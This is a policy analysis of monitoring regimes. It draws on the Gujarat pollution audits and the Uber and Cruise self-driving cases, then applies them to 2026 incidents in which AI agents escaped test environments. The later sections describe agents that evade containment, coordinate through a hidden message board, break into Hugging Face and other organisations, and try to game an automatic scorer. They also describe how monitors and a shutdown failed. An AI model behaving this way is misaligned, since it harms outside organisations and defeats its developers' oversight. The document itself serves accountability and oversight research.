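- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
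- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

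Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93 per cent of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, 59 per cent of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

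Under the new system, false reports of this kind were about 80 per cent less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more violations at the factories that no longer hired and paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The change in who paid the auditors was part of a package, so Duflo and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the other changes. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor, and if factories hire the auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when somebody does repeat the readings. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When it began, the pollution levels in reports under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard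 deviation, a measure of how widely the readings vary. But the bonus was not randomised separately, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

The researchers had pollution measured at factories in both groups about six months after the last audit, and it was also lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

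The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The board threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70 per cent when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

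Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They caution that two years may be too short a trial, since auditors and the people who check them could start to collude.

### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, using the board's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the board doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The sample was 960 factories, half of which were assigned extra visits (*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018). The factories had received a little over one inspection each on average in the year before the study. Doubling the rate only slightly increased compliance with the pollution limits.

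The researchers think the extra inspectors mostly went to the wrong factories. When the board chooses where to send inspectors, it concentrates on the factories it expects to be the dirtiest. Those may get ten inspections a year, while half of all factories get fewer than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a statistical model of the board's decisions, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections targeted by the board lead to three times as much clean-up as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment.

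An inspector who finds a moderate violation also has little effect if the board rarely punishes moderate violations. The board left factories that received no extra visits alone in about 83 per cent of recorded rounds. Special leniency towards the experimental group does not explain the weak result, because the officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from that group and responded to similar findings in similar ways.

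One case in the supplement illustrates how much the penalty could matter. A factory did nothing after inspectors visited in September 2008. In January the board ordered it to close, and 16 days later it had installed pollution-control equipment. Two more inspections soon after brought no recorded response. The board issued another closure order in May, and the factory changed its production process within eight days. The researchers also sent some factories a letter reminding them of the limits. The letter had no significant effect, but it went out only shortly before the final measurements.

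The two Gujarat experiments therefore tentatively suggest that a regulator can gain more from accurate reports than from additional visits. Both interventions left the share of readings within the limit almost unchanged, but they differed in their estimated effects on average pollution. The supplement's estimate for extra inspections is close to zero, though its margin of error is wide enough to include a modest fall. The estimate for the audit reform is also imprecise.

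### What an AI regulator could borrow

The result about hiring and payment is the most relevant to AI, because developers generally choose the outsiders who test their models. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access as well as money. In Gujarat, professional qualifications, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence did not stop auditors from writing what their clients wanted. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, though they warn their results may not hold in other sectors.

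A regulator could also back-check outside evaluations of AI models by having a second team repeat a random fifth of them without warning the first team. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that was tested and give both teams the same tools and access. Because a model can behave differently each time it runs, the teams would need to compare averages over many runs.

The inspection experiment suggests that the number of reviews is a poor measure of external monitoring. An AI regulator with few inspectors would do better to concentrate on tests where an escape could do serious damage, such as hacking evaluations connected to the internet, than to spread its visits evenly. It would still have reason to inspect some tests at random, because targeting depends on knowing beforehand which tests are risky, and the developer has most of that knowledge. Even the Gujarat board,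 with years of records, had poor information about which factories were dirty.

A developer must also expect a bad finding to have consequences. About 10 per cent of the audited factories had lost their water or power at least once in the year before the audit experiment, so the factories had reason to take the board seriously. An AI auditor lacks that support if nobody who receives its report can stop a test.

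Around three in ten factories submitted no audit in a typical year under either system, even though the board could legally close them for it, and some of the dirtiest factories seem to have been among them. Where access to AI models is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide are likewise likely to refuse it.

### Where AI differs from a factory

Back-checks work well for pollution because two teams with the same instruments should get about the same reading, which they can compare with a fixed limit. In Gujarat, the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The danger in an AI test is harder to check because it is the chance of something that usually has not happened yet, and no instrument measures that chance. An auditor can verify that engineers checked a test environment for routes to the internet, but judging how likely an agent is to find a route they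 missed takes expertise and some guesswork.

Gujarat also had a settled standard. Without one, an auditor who wants to please a client can choose an easier test or describe a worrying result mildly instead of inventing a number. A second team that repeats the test may then find nothing false in the report. Paying auditors from a central fund would weaken the motive for doing this, but back-checks would be less likely to catch it than to catch an invented number.

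The small number of frontier developers creates problems for both regulators and researchers. A new auditor can learn how a textile factory works in a day, but might need months to understand a developer's training and testing systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. They also argue that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

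The federal OSHA trial had more than 13,000 workplaces and still could not quite distinguish a 3 per cent fall in serious injuries from chance. A randomised trial of a dozen AI companies could not detect a similar change in rare accidents. A more practical experiment would randomly select some of the many tests inside each company for outside review and count skipped precautions instead of accidents. However, the same engineers would probably run both reviewed and unreviewed tests, and might become more careful in all of them. Something like this seems to have happened in Gujarat, where auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system once back-checks had begun there. Such spillover would improve safety but make the effect of the reviews look smaller than it was.

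Factories and ordinary workplaces also differ from AI laboratories in what they produce. The inspectors and auditors in these studies watched routine operations, and the researchers measured injuries, pollution, jobs and sales, but not whether closer monitoring led firms to give up useful experiments. An AI developer could respond to inspectors by making its tests safer or by running fewer of them, and these studies don't show how much it would do of each.

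## Self-driving car tests in Arizona and California

Self-driving car tests resemble frontier AI testing more than factory inspections do, because the developer is testing an unfinished AI system that it expects to fail, and strangers are nearby when it does. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and the states regulate drivers and road use. No federal standard covered self-driving software in the 2010s, so each state decided how closely to watch the tests. California and Arizona made very different choices, and the ride-hailing company Uber moved its tests from California to Arizona.

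### What each state asked of developers

California adopted its first testing rules in 2014. Nobody could operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as the rules permitted (Autoblog, 2014). A developer needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, later summarised the conditions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A developer had to train its operators, test the cars in controlled conditions first, and keep someone in the car who was driving or actively monitoring it. The developer could not charge passengers.

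The developer also had to report crashes and, once a year, its disengagements. California DMV's *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines these as occasions when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed or because safety requires it. The DMV published the reports. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, from a campaign group that wanted strict rules, listed some early figures, from which the last column follows:

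| Company | Miles in autonomous mode | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Ford | 590 | 3 | 197 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 146 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |

The figures can't be used to rank the companies by safety. Some companies drove very little, and driving a mile on a quiet road is easier than in a city centre. A developer can also improve its figure by letting the software run closer to its limits, while a cautious developer that switches it off early looks worse. The NTSB repeated this criticism, and according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), developers also called the count a poor measure of technical progress. Even so, Californians could learn who was testing, how far the cars drove and why people had to take over.

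In 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support self-driving tests. The Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* lists one main condition, that a licensed driver authorised by the developer monitor and operate the vehicle, though that person could be outside the car. The order created an oversight committee but did not direct the state's transportation department to require applications.

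On 1 March 2018 a second order added conditions for cars with nobody inside. Their developers had to state in writing, within 60 days of starting, that the cars met federal standards and could come to a safe stop after a failure. The transportation department had no process for checking these statements. Uber always had someone in the car, so it did not have to submit one.

### Uber leaves San Francisco

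Uber began its San Francisco tests on 14 December 2016 without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*, the rules covered vehicles that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person, and Uber said its cars could not drive that way. Canadian Underwriter's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* pointed out that Uber still promoted the cars as self-driving, and that 20 other companies had the permit.

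A week later, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. It invited Uber to apply for a permit, but the company said it did not plan to and would look for somewhere else to use the cars. KQED reported that Uber had already warned it might go where the rules were friendlier.

Arizona welcomed Uber the next day. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required" and expressed hope that more companies would follow.

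The permit cost only $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, so the fee cannot explain Uber's refusal. Uber argued publicly that California's definition did not cover its cars. It may have wanted to avoid conceding that point, or to avoid publishing its disengagements, but its actual motive is unknown.

### How Uber ran the tests in Tempe

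By March 2018 Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators at its centre in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, one of the cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk.

Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. It kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions with each change, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

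The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to delay braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's limit on braking, and in that situation it was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

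Volvo had built an automatic emergency brake into the car, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way of ranking conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its brake avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the British organisation Thatcham Research also found in a track test that the brake would have avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly. The technical problem was evidently solvable, because when Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's brake on.

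With the brake off and Uber's own braking restricted, safety depended heavily on the person in the driver's seat. Until autumn 2017, each car had also carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this work and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, used two operators. Uber's driver now had to glance at the tablet occasionally, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped watching the road.

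The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

A camera had recorded the operator throughout. Uber's managers could have checked such videos, but rarely did unless somebody reported a problem. Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The company therefore knew that operators used their phones while the cars drove themselves, and it removed the second person during the same period. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received a performance award at the end of 2017.

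Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had never worked in safety management. The NTSB blamed this poor safety culture for the unit's weak supervision and its failure to plan for inattentive operators.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's failings as contributing causes and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department as a further factor. It believed the state should have required developers to apply for permission with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and should have had experts review the plan.

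A California permit might not have prevented the Tempe crash either. The conditions the NTSB listed did not require a second operator, active factory-installed automatic emergency braking or regular checks of the videos of operators. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which state officials said the crash had strongly influenced, called for either two people in the front seats or one with enhanced training for tests above 25 mph.

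### What the crash cost, and whom

Herzberg died, and Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. The operator lost her job when the Tempe centre closed in May 2018. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its tests a week later. When Uber started again in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its self-driving unit still attracted investment in 2019, when Toyota, Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put in $1 billion at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But Uber gave up the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora under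 a deal announced in December 2020. It is unclear how much the crash contributed to that decision, since Uber was also losing money and the pandemic had hit its main business.

Weak deterrence does not explain well why Uber left out inexpensive precautions. Uber's own loss was large, even if others suffered more, and it could not have expected to hide the crash. Someone called the emergency services within about two minutes, and police were at the scene four minutes later. In the terms of the earlier example of a careful and a quick test, the chance of outsiders tracing a fatal crash was close to 1.

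Misjudgment explains it better. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. People are bad at watching for the failures of a machine that rarely fails, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber's managers may have become complacent too. Haste probably also played a part, since removing the second operator put more cars on the road.

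Because external monitoring was weak, outsiders had little chance of learning about the skipped precautions before a death, though they were certain to learn of the death itself. Crash reports alone would not have helped them much. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car. The test car had hit something only twice, once a bent post and once a parked car. A regulator reading that list might have felt reassured, but would have had good reason to intervene after learning about the 18 phone violations and the missing second operator.

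### What Cruise left out

Cruise had California permits, including one for running cars with nobody inside. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned about the dragging only later, from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, concluded in January 2024 that Cruise staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. It found that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the crucial part, and that employees who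 knew about the dragging did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In 2024, California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

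California's stricter rules required Cruise to report crashes and gave it something valuable to lose, but they also gave it a reason to play down a bad crash. The DMV discovered the omission because another agency already knew what had happened. If every agency had relied on Cruise's account, the dragging might have stayed hidden longer. Regulators could reduce this dependence by collecting the car's original video and sensor data after any serious crash, without waiting for the company to describe it.

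Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the Tempe crash, while California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. A state with few testing rules can still act quickly after a conspicuous failure, but it is much less likely to notice the carelessness that comes before one.

### How much the move to Arizona proves

Uber's move fits the claim that developers seek lighter monitoring. The company turned down a cheap permit, warned that it might leave, and went to a state that advertised requiring no permits. This is fairly good evidence that one developer considered the rules when choosing where to test, but much weaker evidence that lighter rules made Uber less careful.

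By the time of the crash, Uber was testing in San Francisco again, and in Pittsburgh, Toronto and two cities in Arizona. If Arizona's light monitoring had led Uber to remove the second operator, it would probably have kept two people in its California cars. The NTSB describes the change as company policy and doesn't mention a difference between states. Uber had been willing to defy the DMV, so it may also have been less careful than its rivals wherever it tested.

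Most developers stayed in California, which had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator by January 2019. In Pennsylvania, where applying was voluntary, all six companies testing obtained a permit, although officials sent every application back for more information or clarification. The state's transportation department thought companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. Companies could not get similar approval from NHTSA's voluntary safety reports, because the agency did not evaluate them, and only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019. Companies may accept outside scrutiny more readily when they benefit from passing it.

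Crash rates cannot show how the states' testing rules affected risk-taking either. Arizona did not collect reports like California's, and the two states differ in weather, traffic and the companies that test there. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state testing rules improve safety. Two states and a handful of companies are too few to separate the effect of the rules from other differences, which the randomised trials of inspections could do. A better comparison would examine one company's precautions in several states during the same months, such as how many people it puts in each car and how often it checks the videos of them.

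An AI developer could move its tests more easily than Uber did, because it needs computing power instead of roads. It can rent that computing power in another state or country without anyone outside the company noticing, whereas Uber's departure from San Francisco made the news the same day.

### The rules in 2026

Federal rules now require companies in both states to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and covers crashes in which the self-driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the car strikes a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if an air bag inflates. They report less serious crashes monthly, but only if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000 and certain other conditions are met, according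 to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

The amended order is more lenient in some respects. Mondaq reported that an earlier version gave companies one day to report a death or an injury requiring hospital treatment, and that NHTSA planned to make crash reporting permanent through a regulation. In 2026, NHTSA still described the amended order as its current requirement.

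New California rules for self-driving cars took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm West Coast Trial Lawyers. Companies must report system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, as well as collisions and miles driven. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law now send the DMV a formal report.

Arizona's rules have changed less. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* notes that a 2021 law codified much of the governor's 2018 order, which had added no safety conditions specific to tests with a person in the car. A federal order would now require a company to report a crash like the one in Tempe to a federal regulator within five days. But it would not require the company to report that it had removed the second operator from its test cars or caught 18 other operators on their phones. Reporting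 laws for frontier AI could leave the same gap if they cover only accidents.

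## AI tests that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents in several tests and training runs got onto the internet against their developers' intentions, and some broke into or interfered with other organisations' systems. The July intrusion into Hugging Face has the fullest public record. OpenAI has published the dates when its staff noticed signs of trouble in the weeks before the intrusion, and what they decided each time.

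The intrusion happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, and a research model it never planned to release. The agents left the test environment by exploiting flaws they found in the software around them.

### The warnings before the breach

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in a training run had reached the internet by 26 May, although OpenAI had blocked their access. Around the same time, an internal team noticed this and saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, even though the agents were supposed to work separately. Six weeks later, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

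The delay also affected the models. The research model behind most of the July attack was trained while these openings existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during training.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the network inside its research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI reported this decision but not the reasons for it. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but responders found evidence of that only on 5 July.

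The responders had evidence that the isolation had already failed, because they knew that agents in separate tests were communicating. The network scan alone would not have been alarming, since scanning is part of hacking and this was a hacking test. Stopping the run would have caused a delay and wasted some computing.

The volume of the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the routes it knew about. OpenAI told the service's maker about one flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again within about a day.

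The staff had treated the problem mainly as a software fault they could patch, and they then gave the same models the same kind of tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the later breach primarily as a security issue, and only afterwards as a result of how its models approached hard tasks.

OpenAI did not stop the tests on 27 June, when the agents' activity had caused no obvious loss, but it did stop them when the activity disrupted its own work. This is consistent with a company paying more attention to its own losses than to other people's. However, the responders also found much stronger evidence of a break-in on 5 July, which could explain the difference just as well.

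### The breach and the search for its source

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared related to hacking tests.

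Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of a group of its research computers, and a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) told the public the following day.

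OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face breach to connect it with its own agents. Its alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned its own systems, not what the agents were doing to Hugging Face.

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a total lack of oversight and argued that the agents had not tried hard to hide from OpenAI. The company's later findings partly support him. The agents tried to mislead the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and its logs survived. There was some oversight, since security tools had raised alerts and people had investigated them, but for weeks nobody at OpenAI combined those alerts with what the internal team had seen in May.

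### Weaker safeguards on research than on products

The ExploitGym tests ran without OpenAI's production safeguards, the filters, instructions and reviews that apply to its customers' AI systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that before July, AI monitors read the models' written reasoning in many of the company's main training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. The monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, even though those tests measured the hacking ability of a model without its usual restrictions.

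Research models arguably need stronger containment than products do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, notes that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training.

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also estimates that production settings can make agents far less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The company's August post put the reduction at more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI's technical report described the experiments as preliminary and also gave a result for its coding product, where the behaviour fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level.

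Both estimates come from OpenAI, and no outsider has confirmed them. For its review of the incident, the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour involved. If its current monitors benefited from that work, they would do well on the July records but could miss a new kind of failure. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June.

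Even if each agent had been a hundred times less likely to join, the breach might still have happened, because about 700 agents took part and about seven would remain. That estimate is crude, since agents encouraged one another and a smaller group might never have formed. But a single agent that gets out can do harm, so a low average rate of such behavior is not enough when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents.

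### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their visit to OpenAI's offices was planned for two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice and they spent six days there. OpenAI also supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

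The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the required answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's first public account, in July, had said that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to their tests.

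OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover several matters relevant to judging OpenAI's conduct: the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers therefore could not test OpenAI's account of why its staff missed the earlier warnings. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions in these matters comes from the company itself.

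The quantity of data also weakened the review. The three reviewers had six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and they sometimes accepted the attacking agents' own view of events. The reviewers saw no sign that their AI agents had deliberately deceived them, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

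OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The reviewers said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and his co-authors acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that the fear of discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

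The pollution auditors in Gujarat also depended on the companies they examined, and many falsified their readings. Nothing suggests that the reviewers in this case falsified anything, and the published findings embarrassed OpenAI. Such dependence more likely affects which questions reviewers get to ask. The Decoder reported that METR has since described what a thorough investigation would need, including interviews with staff, complete records, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data.

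### Other incidents and how they became public

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, starting in April. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incidents itself and found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

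The table compares these breaches with events at OpenAI, including a further escape in September.

| Incident | Date of event | When the developer knew | Public disclosure | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at OpenAI get unauthorised internet access | By 26 May | Late May | By 26 August | OpenAI staff |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service | 26 June to 4 July | 5 July | By 26 August | OpenAI |
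| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach one day after linking it to its own agents, but the public learned of the unauthorised access in May only after the breach drew attention to the company. These cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and the table leaves out undisclosed incidents.

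Other disclosures came slowly and with little detail. In September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI had kept quiet about agents that took over a wiki. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cited newspaper reports that these problems had affected the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened* described another case, in which agents got into data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

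OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations when it thinks they need protection, and lets them decide whether to speak publicly. This is reasonable when an organisation has not yet repaired a weakness, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how serious the incidents were. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public.

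Outside testers can create the same hazard. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in cyber tests. The report is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models. A tester that gives a capable agent hacking tasks has to contain it just as a developer does. When more organisations test the same model, outsiders learn more about it, but more test environments could fail.

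### Pauses, alerts and a new rule for stopping

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach alone. It had also judged that Astra, a new model that it said was not involved in the attack, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its own policy required a pause in that case, so the pause cannot be attributed to the breach alone.

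OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the same class as Astra, the requirement also covers all other tool use. A monitor that detects dangerous behaviour alerts researchers and security engineers.

The company also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run had continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop.

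### The run that kept going on 20 September

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the problem in 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, or two hours according to California's complaint.

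Detection had plainly improved since July, but OpenAI's ability to stop a run had not improved as much. Even without an automatic shutdown, the 30-minute rule should have led staff to pause a run after a severe alert. Either OpenAI did not class this alert as severe, the warning reached staff late, or staff did not follow the rule.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models a second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

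OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked. During the pause, it had set teams of agents to look for ways out of the strengthened environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found more previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. The company said it had found no easy route out that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

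This experiment was more useful than the July tests because OpenAI was looking for escapes instead of assuming they would not happen. It still carried risk, because the agents did get online. Their success means that earlier reviews had missed ways out, and the repairs cover only the ones found in this search.

### Why the tests ran with so little protection

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would prevent the company from measuring how well a model can hack, which it needs to know to decide what protection customers' versions require. But this does not explain the missing monitors, because a system that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not lower the model's score.

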